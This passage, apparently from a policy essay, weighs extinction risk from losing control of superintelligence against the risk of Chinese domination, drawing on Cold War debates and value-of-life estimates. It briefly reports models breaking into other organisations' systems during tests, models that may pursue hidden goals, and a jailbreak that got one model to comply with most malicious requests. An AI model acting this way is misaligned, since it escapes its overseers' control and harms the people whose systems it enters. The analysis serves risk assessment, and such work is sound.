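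The choice depends heavily on that equal weighting. Suppose that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system. If the United States holds back, the 20 percent chance that China builds then divides into a 2 percent chance of losing control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese domination. Treating loss of control as extinction, as the example does, holding back is better if

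2% + 18% × k < 10%,

which is true when k is below about 0.44. A state that considered domination a third as bad as extinction would not build, even though it accepted every probability in the example.

The result depends just as much on how likely China is to go ahead. If the chance were 50 percent instead of 20, holding back would be better only if k were below about 0.11. At 80 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.03. If China were certain to build, and just as likely to lose control, holding back would do nothing for human survival, and the United States should build even if it minded domination only slightly. The case for holding back also weakens if China would be more careless. If China had a 50 percent chance of losing control, its 20 percent chance of building would alone create as much extinction risk as the American project.

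Other changes to the example favour restraint. It assumes that all is well if the United States builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this would give the few people in charge of the system enormous power over other Americans and make a successful coup far more likely. Suppose that a controlled American superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of producing a tyranny at home, and that this would be as bad as foreign domination. Building would then carry a 9 percent chance of tyranny on top of the 10 percent chance of extinction, and holding back would be better whenever k was below about 0.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts suggest that this concern is reasonable. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will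 have become authoritarian by 2040.

### Whether guesses can guide policy

All these probabilities are guesses, and many people think it unwise to base policy on them. AI Impacts replies that every policy on a new technology is a bet about the future. A government that declines to estimate the risk and continues at full speed has acted as though the risk were low. The chance of foreign domination is also a guess. Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, but he didn't say how likely that was, or how likely it was to lead to domination. If uncertainty were a reason to ignore the danger of extinction, it would also be a reason to ignore the danger of foreign domination.

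The objection still has some force, because credible guesses about the risk of extinction vary enough to change the answer. Suppose again that a pause would make domination 15 points more likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and thinks a pause would eliminate it should support the pause if k is below about 0.67. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent should support it only if k is below about 0.007, meaning that domination is less than a hundredth as bad as extinction, even if a pause would eliminate the risk. For this second person, national advantage is a serious reason against a pause, and it is neither irrational nor callous to say so.

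A rough estimate of the risk is enough to justify measures with smaller downsides. Shulman and Thornley observe that many precautions are justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. Jones similarly argues in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large action. A rough estimate would also be enough for a pause that made foreign domination only slightly more likely, but a pause that made it much more likely would need better evidence.

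### Counting only American lives

Another objection is that governments owe more to their own citizens than to humanity as a whole. A president might agree that extinction would be a tragedy for the species but feel bound to put American security first. But the survival argument holds even if the president favors Americans, because extinction would kill them too.

US agencies already compare the risk of death with other costs by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets it at $14.2 million. A safety rule that reduced the annual chance of death by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people would save one life a year on average, so the department would consider it worth up to $142 per person per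 year.

By the same reckoning, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $142,000 to each person who faces it. For 340 million Americans, a 1 percent risk of extinction has an expected cost of about $48 trillion. That is more than a year and a half of US economic output, and it excludes the value of foreigners' lives and those of future generations.

The figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to avoid much smaller risks, and few households could pay $142,000 per person in a single year. Jones therefore spreads the cost over time. Using an older value of $10 million per life, Jones reasons that if people will face a 1 percent risk once in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it entirely could be worth 5 to 10 percent of national income every year until then.

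Real precautions would remove only part of the risk, so Jones also estimates how much safety spending is worthwhile when it might not work well. In the simplest version of the model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the effectiveness of the spending times the size of the risk times the value of a life in years of consumption. Jones assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending would reduce the risk by only 0.01 percent of its size, that the risk is 1 percent, and that a life is worth 180 years of average consumption, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Under the fuller model's standard assumptions, the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP, and the average across many simulations with different assumptions is above 8 percent. The best share can be zero if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

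Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it threatened. The comparison shows that Americans have paid heavily to reduce a risk of death but, as Jones concedes, not that they paid the right amount. Jones also assumes that AI development continues and that money makes it safer, so the results do not directly support stopping. But they give survival a monetary value, which can be compared with the cost of losing national advantage.

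In the earlier example, a pause reduced the chance of extinction by three points. At the official value of a life, that reduction is worth $426,000 to each American. The pause also made domination 15 points more likely, so it would do more harm than good only if avoiding domination were worth more than $2.84 million to each American. That is one-fifth of the value of a life, the same threshold as before. Expressing k in dollars doesn't make it easier to determine, but it turns it into the more familiar question of how much people would pay, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid living under a rival's control.

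In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier writes that the paper's main conclusion "seems incontrovertible" but that it doesn't specify who would do the spending. Governments that each spent on behalf of their own citizens would probably produce too little safety. If the United States reduced the risk of extinction, people in every country would benefit, but a government that counted only Americans would ignore most of the lives it saved. Every other government would have the same reason to hold back and let someone else pay. A country that puts its own citizens first could therefore still justify a large sacrifice for survival, but it would also have a reason to ask the others to share the cost, as they would in a mutual pause.

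Loyalty can still affect the decision by changing k. Americans would lose a great deal if China dominated the United States, while people in a third country might care less about which great power was stronger. An American government is entitled to give its own citizens' freedom more weight than an impartial observer would, but it must also consider the risk to their lives. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears's point that no state can survive the end of humanity, so a threat to humanity is also a threat to national security. They add that a state might still accept that threat if it thought a threat from a rival was more likely. Patriotism cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about probabilities and the value of k.

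### The nuclear precedent

Governments already accept some risk of catastrophe for the sake of security. The nuclear powers keep thousands of warheads because they believe the weapons deter attack, even though an accident or a miscalculation could kill billions. If accepting that risk is reasonable, a government might think it reasonable to accept some risk from AI as well.

Shulman and Thornley cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 percent. But Ord thought humanity would very probably recover from such a war, and put the chance that nuclear war would permanently destroy humanity's potential at about one in 1,000. He put the same risk from advanced AI at one in ten. By these estimates, governments have accepted a risk of mass death from nuclear war comparable to the one many experts see in AI, but a risk to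 humanity's whole future that is about a hundred times smaller.

Governments' acceptance of a risk doesn't show that they were right to accept it. Shulman and Thornley think the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear war and other catastrophes. Rendall and colleagues argue that decades without nuclear war have made societies complacent, and that they act as though deterrence will work forever when it is almost certain to fail eventually. They fear that early AI systems that appear well aligned could cause the same complacency. They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

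The nuclear precedent is good evidence against the strong version of the argument, at least as an account of what governments and voters will accept. Few Americans have wanted their country to disarm alone just because it might slightly reduce the chance of extinction. The precedent is weaker evidence for racing to superintelligence because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, nuclear weapons need people to operate them, whereas a superintelligence could act by itself. A government with a nuclear arsenal can still reduce the danger by taking weapons off alert, improving its warning systems or negotiating cuts, but a government that lost control of a superintelligence might have no way to do so.

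## Whether domination by a rival could be as bad as extinction

The choice between a pause and a race depends heavily on k, which measures how bad domination by a rival would be compared with extinction. A k close to 0 favours a pause, and a k close to 1 often favours racing. k could even exceed 1, because an endless tyranny might be worse than no future. Scientists and philosophers faced versions of this question about Nazi Germany in the 1940s and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

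### Compton's limit

In a 1959 article in The American Weekly, "The bomb – the end of the world?", the novelist Pearl Buck made public Arthur Compton's remark that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind. Compton ran the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors for the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became the project's scientific director, took the problem to Compton.

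According to Buck's passage in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton also set a limit and would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in one million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

If Buck's account is right, Compton was willing to risk extinction only if the chance was below three in a million. Suppose that stopping the project would have made a Nazi victory 10 percentage points more likely. Someone with Compton's limit would then be treating Nazi rule as only 0.00003 times as bad as extinction. A 3 percent chance of extinction from AI would be 10,000 times that limit.

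There are good reasons to doubt the account. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe denied that there had ever been a three-in-a-million chance of ignition, which he said was impossible. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. If Buck copied from the memoir, those quotations at least come from Compton, but the three-in-a-million limit is less well supported.

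Physicists were not quite as certain as Bethe later suggested. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, note that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition "could not be deemed impossible". A report completed the year after the first test found that hot air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In the 1950s, experiments with a purpose-built accelerator showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. The physicists could therefore calculate a safety margin and later check it by experiment. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for loss of control, so a government that adopted Compton's limit today could not tell whether a new system met it.

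### Better red than dead

Writing about nuclear war in 1958, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell said that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament shortened this to "better red than dead", and anti-communists reversed it to "better dead than red".

Russell's statement is easy to accept because it compares two certain outcomes. A more controversial version concerned risk. A hostile cover story in Christianity Today quoted a summary of the views of Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee, according to which nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, but that was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Choosing disarmament on these terms means accepting probable domination to avoid a merely possible war, so the choice depends on how likely each outcome is as well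 as on which is worse.

The American philosopher Sidney Hook, who debated Russell in The New Leader that year, called it "patently absurd" to suppose that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender (Hook 1962). He saw a third possibility, in which the balance of terror lasted until both sides disarmed under proper controls. Hook also warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up both red and dead. A unilateral pause could have a similar result if China took the lead in AI and then lost control of its system.

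Hook also doubted that people could throw off Communist rule once they had accepted it. Resistance movements under Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or still hostile to Germany. Hook argued that a Communist dictatorship would organise a fake underground to catch its opponents. If it had the world's only nuclear weapons, it could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face destruction. People who had disarmed to avoid nuclear destruction would have the same reason to obey.

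Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962), the symposium in which Hook's essay appeared, dismissed both slogans and saw no point in making the terrible choice while there were still ways to avoid it. Supporters of a mutual pause can say the same about AI. But a government negotiating a pause must decide how much risk of Chinese cheating to accept, which requires at least a rough idea of how bad domination would be.

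Philosophers later made the dispute more precise. Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons carries a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, while disarming unilaterally carries a 30 percent chance of Soviet domination. Under a rule called maximin, the best choice is the one whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nuclear war is worse than domination, maximin favours disarming even if the chance of war is one in a billion.

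Gregory Kavka, in *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), rejected maximin for this problem. He argued that when nobody can put reliable numbers on the probabilities or the harms, but people can tell which disaster is more likely, they should choose whatever makes disaster of either kind least likely. In the example, that means keeping the weapons.

In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), Douglas Lackey compared expected harms instead and concluded that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons. One of his main reasons was that a Soviet strike on a disarmed country would kill far fewer people than a war between two nuclear powers. With the numbers above, comparing expected harms favours keeping the weapons only if domination is more than a sixth as bad as nuclear war.

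Kavka's rule avoids having to estimate k, but it is reasonable only if the two disasters are about equally bad. If one were a thousand times worse, it would be foolish to accept a higher chance of it for a small cut in the total chance of disaster. The state in Katzke and Futerman's example reasoned in much the same way as Kavka when it built superintelligence because it counted Chinese military superiority as no better than loss of control. Whether that reasoning is right for AI depends on whether domination is comparable to extinction, which the rule cannot settle.

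Lackey's method applies to AI better than his conclusion does. A country without nuclear weapons might suffer less in a war, but a country that stops developing AI gets no protection from a system that escapes control elsewhere. However, a pause is less dangerous than disarmament in one respect, because the United States would keep its nuclear weapons, chips and existing models, and could resume training.

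The end of Soviet rule in Eastern Europe is some evidence for Russell's side. It ended after about 45 years, and the countries recovered much of their freedom. Anyone who had brought about human extinction in 1960 to avoid Soviet rule would have given up the whole future to escape a regime that had about 30 years left. But the Soviet Union collapsed while it had rich and powerful opponents, which a regime that ruled everywhere would not have.

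### How a tyranny could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have usually ended because they lost a war or because new leaders no longer believed in the system. Stalin's and Mao's successors loosened control, and Mikhail Gorbachev went much further. Comparison with freer countries encouraged such changes by showing how badly the system was performing. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer countries to be compared with. Technology might also solve the problem of succession, for instance by prolonging the ruler's life.

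Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes because both destroy humanity's long-term potential.

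AI strengthens the argument because it could replace many of the people whose cooperation dictators have always needed. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, police officers can warn a suspect, and generals can plot a coup. AI could also read every message and follow every citizen, which no human secret police has the staff to do. A ruler could also leave an AI system with instructions to enforce the regime's laws after his death. Human heirs may change their minds, but developers can copy software exactly and check each copy against the original. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose an AI race, still call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable because superintelligence would offer enormous powers of coercion and manipulation.

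However, a tyranny could become permanent only under several conditions. The regime would need to keep control of the AI that runs its army and police, possibly for centuries. If it failed, the outcome would be loss of human control over AI rather than a permanent dictatorship. The regime would also need a decisive strategic advantage over every other country. Otherwise, the foreign opponents and examples in Caplan's account would remain. Finally, the ruler would have to want the regime to last forever without reform, and hand power only to people or machines that wanted the same.

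History is a limited guide because, although no tyranny has lasted forever, none has had advanced AI. Harsh regimes can be durable even without it. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, despite famine and a much richer democracy across the border. But China helps sustain North Korea, so its survival doesn't show that a totalitarian regime could last without outside support.

Caplan's argument can also count against some ways of enforcing a pause. He feared that leaders might use the threat of other catastrophes to justify a world government, which could then become totalitarian. An agreement between independent states to monitor large data centres would be far from a world government, but a single global authority with the power to inspect every computer would be much closer. Anyone who gives permanent tyranny a high k should worry about such an authority as well as domination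 by a rival.

### Three outcomes with very different values of k

"Domination" covers outcomes that differ enormously. A rival's dominance might last a few decades and then decline, as the Soviet Union's did. The rival might establish a permanent autocracy in which people lived in comfort but could never choose or remove their rulers. Or it might inflict cruelty on a vast scale forever.

As a rough assumption, suppose that foreign hegemony would last 30 years and take away 40 percent of the value of each year of life during that time. Suppose also that a permanent but comfortable autocracy would take away 20 percent each year, and permanent mass cruelty 150 percent, so that most people would be better off not existing. Then k is the share of value lost each year, multiplied by the share of the future during which the loss continues. Americans alive today have about 40 years left to live on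 average. For comparison, the last column of the table counts everyone who might live over the next 10,000 years.

| Outcome | Value lost each year | k, counting people alive now | k, counting the next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemony that ends after 30 years | 40% | 0.3 | 0.0012 |
| Permanent, comfortable autocracy | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Permanent mass cruelty | 150% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Temporary domination matters a good deal to the people who live through it, but it is almost trivial beside the loss of all future generations. Permanent domination would affect all those generations too, so this difference in scale disappears. People who care most about the distant future can therefore be terrified of permanent Chinese domination while worrying little about a century of it.

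The comfortable autocracy is the hardest of the three to judge. People there might enjoy good health, long lives and interesting work, and many people today live under autocracies without thinking their lives worthless, which supports a low k. But Ord's approach compares the outcome with what humanity could have achieved, not only with life today. If a free civilisation would eventually have become ten times better than the autocracy, locking in the autocracy would lose 90 percent of the future's value, and k would be 0.9. Someone who doubts that such gains are likely, or thinks people have no duty to achieve them, will still favour a low k.

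Mass cruelty is the one case in the table where k exceeds 1. Outsiders often had to end the worst regimes in history. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Vietnam's invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. If one regime ruled the world, there would be no outsiders to intervene. But even a brutal government usually has reasons to limit its cruelty, such as needing productive workers. AI might remove that reason by doing the work, but that wouldn't give rulers a motive to torment people they no longer needed.

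Policymakers deciding whether to pause would not know how domination by a rival would turn out, so they need to average over the possible outcomes. Suppose it has a 75 percent chance of ending after 30 years, a 20 percent chance of becoming a comfortable autocracy and a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent mass cruelty. Then k is about 0.12 over the next 10,000 years, and about 0.34 if only people alive now count. The pause in the earlier example, which cut the chance of extinction by 3 points and raised the chance of domination by 15, was better if k was below 0.2. Someone who counted future generations would therefore support that pause, while someone who counted only people alive now would oppose it.

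These percentages are invented, but they show how much the disagreement depends on the chance of cruelty. In the long-run calculation, the 5 percent chance of cruelty contributes more to k than the other two outcomes together. If that chance rose above about 11 percent and the chance of temporary hegemony fell by the same amount, even the person who counted future generations would oppose the pause. The strongest case for a high k therefore has to show that a rival would be fairly likely to create a permanent and terrible regime, which requires much more evidence than showing that it is authoritarian now.

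Some people reject this kind of averaging because they would rather die than live under a tyrant, and many soldiers and dissidents have acted on that belief. But those who died resisting tyranny usually hoped that others would survive to be free, and extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Individuals who prefer death to subjection also make that choice only for themselves, whereas an official who risks extinction makes it for billions of others, including people in countries that no rival was threatening.

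### Chinese and American control

The relevant comparison is between a world led by China and one led by the United States. The prospect of a very bad Chinese-led world would be a weak reason to race if an American-led one would probably be almost as bad.

Those who see a large difference point first to how the Chinese Communist Party governs at home. It allows no competitive national elections or independent courts, censors political speech, and has interned Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in huge numbers. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could treat its opponents abroad the same way. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States remained a liberal democracy. They cite the power that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have accumulated as a warning of what happens without checks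 and balances.

American behaviour after 1945 gives this view some support. Hook pointed out that when the United States alone had atomic weapons, it did not use them to impose its will on Moscow, even though Russell had urged it to threaten to. Instead, it offered to hand its monopoly to an international organisation. But this is only modest evidence about superintelligence. The United States had few bombs in those years and could expect the Soviet Union to build its own, so it never had to choose whether to make its power permanent.

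Others see less difference between American and Chinese dominance. China could dominate the United States without governing it. It might take Taiwan, demand deference in Asia and stop foreign governments from threatening the Communist Party's rule, while Americans went on electing their own leaders. That would be a serious loss for Taiwan and for American allies, but far less bad than extinction. People outside both countries also have less reason than Americans to assume that American control would be benign. Someone in a country that the United States has invaded or sanctioned could see either power as the greater threat.

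The Party's obsession with its own power might also make it more careful with AI, because a government that tolerates no rival has a motive to stop a machine from becoming one. But officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, so the leadership might learn of a dangerous system too late. In the United States, a worried employee can more easily warn the press or Congress.

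Rivals, allies and the risk of war restrain both the United States and China today, so their present conduct is not a reliable guide to what either would do with unlimited power. The difference between their institutions is better evidence than either government's promises. American voters can replace a president who abuses the country's power and courts can overrule one, while Chinese citizens have no comparable means to correct their leaders. This gives the United States an advantage as long as its institutions survive the arrival of superintelligence.

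### Whether winning would preserve American democracy

Katzke and Futerman doubt that those institutions would survive. They start from the same premise as the case for racing, that superintelligence would defeat any military force. If so, whoever controlled it could also overpower everyone else in the United States. The controller might be one company, the head of a government project, or part of the national security establishment. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a very small group.

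A race would make this worse, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, with little chance for Congress or the public to influence what the system was built to do. Katzke and Futerman argue that a safe system would need to hold to moral or constitutional principles even against its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes political philosophy and applied ethics as well as engineering, and a race might leave no time for it. They also suspect that no constitution could restrain so much power, and that the best available outcome might be enlightened despotism. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

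The best reply is that the risk of domination at home is probably smaller than the risk from a Chinese victory, and that Americans can reduce it. The United States has courts, elections, state governments and a free press, while in China one party already holds the power that superintelligence would magnify. Congress could require several independent bodies to approve major uses of superintelligence. Developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, let outside experts check that it does, and keep any one person from changing it secretly. Competition between several American companies might also prevent a single group from gaining complete control.

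This reply shows that the two outcomes are not equivalent. If an American superintelligence carried a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny and a Chinese one a 60 percent chance, an American victory would still be much better. But it would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points rather than 60, so the case for racing would be a third weaker than if an American superintelligence carried no such risk. The proposed safeguards also take time to design and test. They suit a paced programme with a comfortable lead much better than a desperate race, in which officials would be tempted to treat every check as a delay that helps China.

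### How much risk the fear of losing can justify

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring rivals from seeking superintelligence and warn that a "better dead than red" attitude could return in an AI race. In the passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they add that if several powers accepted a double-digit chance of losing control, the result would be "global Russian roulette". For example, if the United States and China each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent, and with a third such country it would be 27 percent.

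The warning describes how officials might think, but does not show that they already think this way. It also identifies the mistake of treating falling behind a rival as equivalent to extinction. A country that falls behind will not necessarily be dominated, and domination will not necessarily become permanent.

Suppose that falling behind China would lead to domination one time in four. Falling behind would then be about 3 percent as bad as extinction with the k of 0.12 from the long-run example, and about 8.5 percent as bad with the k of 0.34 that counts only living people. Leaving aside the chance that China would lose control of its own system, those percentages are also the largest extinction risks worth accepting to avoid falling behind. If falling behind made domination certain, the limits would rise to about 12 and 34 percent. A 10 percent extinction risk would be worth accepting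 only if falling behind led to domination at least 29 percent of the time with the higher k, or more than 80 percent of the time with the lower one.

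## The argument that a pause would cede position to rivals

How much extinction risk is worth accepting to stay ahead of China also depends on what China would do with the lead. Many opponents of a pause argue that Chinese developers would take the lead and keep building dangerous systems, less carefully than American developers do. If they are right, a pause could fail even by the standards of someone who cares only about human survival.

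In its strongest form, the argument makes four claims:

1. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would continue.
2. They would overtake the United States.
3. The country with the most capable AI could dominate all the others.
4. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, but less careful developers would now be running the risk.

Chinese domination would count against a pause only in proportion to k, the badness of domination relative to extinction. Even someone who sets k at zero and sees no value in American dominance would have to take seriously the claim that a rival would develop AI carelessly, because carelessness would raise the chance of extinction itself.

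### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case in June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", in a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, compares two futures. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead and set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, and the Communist Party uses them for automated repression, cyberattacks and military power. The paper calls for tighter controls on chip exports and does not discuss a pause. But it argues that a large lead would help safety, since a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing.

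Officials have been blunter. Scott Bessent opposes a pause because he expects China to keep going, and he told an audience in Washington in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Mike Johnson also warned about losing the race, CBS News reported, but he was objecting to hasty legislation, a much milder measure than a pause.

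At an event in October, Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said that "China's not going to stop". MeriTalk reported that he also thought a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. Of these points, only the one about enforcement is an objection to a mutual pause. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who spoke at the same event, agreed that slowing down was not an option.

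### Whether China would continue

Chinese companies could keep improving their models without the Chinese government racing to superintelligence. There is strong evidence that the companies would continue, but much less evidence that the government is racing.

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match people at most cognitive tasks. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its top leaders had not made it a national target. The government was mainly trying to spread existing AI through the economy, under a programme called AI+, to reduce China's dependence on low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought the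 real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote a later chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies pushed that story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to deny chips. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't make them false.

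Some of the evidence from 2025 is now out of date. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) judged in September that the gap at the frontier was still narrowing. One of Zhou's examples is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. It came fourth among 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Chinese executives now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

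China also has political ambitions for AI. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not speak for the government, and his remark is only about denying dominance to others. But a government with that aim would have to keep its own companies near the frontier.

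The claim that China would continue is sound if the United States pauses alone. Chinese companies have customers to win whether or not Beijing wants superintelligence, and they could overtake paused American companies without a crash programme. It is harder to know whether China would continue if the United States offered a mutual pause.

Evidence on that question appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such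 an authoritative outlet.

But the essay does not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. An extract on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi, 2026), calls for keeping AI under human control and setting red lines while leaving industry room to experiment. It recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing also blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying trust between the great powers, so Chinese negotiators would probably want relief from those controls in return for any restraint. The essay is some evidence that Beijing has considered the danger, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would stop.

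### Whether China would overtake and then dominate

Anthropic itself gives good reasons to doubt that China would overtake the United States quickly. It attributes Chinese companies' recent progress partly to talent, but also to smuggled American chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

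A company that relies on distillation can approach the performance of the model it copies but needs its own research to go further. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies would soon have nothing better to copy. They would then need far more chips to move ahead, so overtaking could take much longer than catching up. A long pause would give them that time, and the US could shorten the time they need by allowing chip exports. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has already let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China, subject to conditions.

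Political scientist Jeffrey Ding sharply criticizes the claim that the leader in AI could dominate everyone else. His ChinAI article *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, including that the contest will be settled by 2028. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding expects the date to keep slipping.

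Another is that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding again points to the slow spread of electricity and similar technologies, and adds that organisations have to adjust to new tools. In a recent example, three OpenAI engineers who built a piece of software entirely with AI-written code spent every Friday for a time cleaning up poor output, and a whole army would have far more to adjust. Ding also doubts that China would put AI to use better than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

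Ding is more convincing about factories and armies than about cyberattacks, which need little new equipment. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model might have found some of those bugs first. Anthropic therefore warns that if a Chinese company had built such a model before an American company did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes that this warning has "some validity", because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require companies to tell the government what their models find. But the rules are ambiguous, and Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

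The timing of recursive self-improvement matters even more. Ding acknowledges that it might speed everything up but gives the possibility little attention. If it happened during a pause, the historical record of slow adoption would be much less reassuring. If it didn't, China might have the best models for a year or two and gain influence and customers without being able to dominate anyone.

### Whether Chinese developers would be less careful

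Anthropic has evidence to support this claim. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique (phrasing meant to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. An assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous weapons requests much less often than American frontier models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

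These results show weaker protection against misuse. They are less informative about loss of control, because a model that helps a criminal is still following a person's instructions. A company could train its models to refuse almost every malicious request and still fail to notice that they pursue goals of their own. The missing evaluations are more worrying, since outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese developers look for such problems.

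American companies also have a poor record of controlling their models. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The absence of similar reports from China might mean that Chinese companies took more care, had less capable models or disclosed less.

National rules don't clearly favour either country. China still lacked a broad AI law in 2025, although its government had been working on one since 2023. The Communist Party's 2024 reform plan proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and in February 2025 Chinese experts launched a government-backed counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. These steps show that China's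 leaders are concerned, but they don't prove that a Chinese company would hold back a dangerous model.

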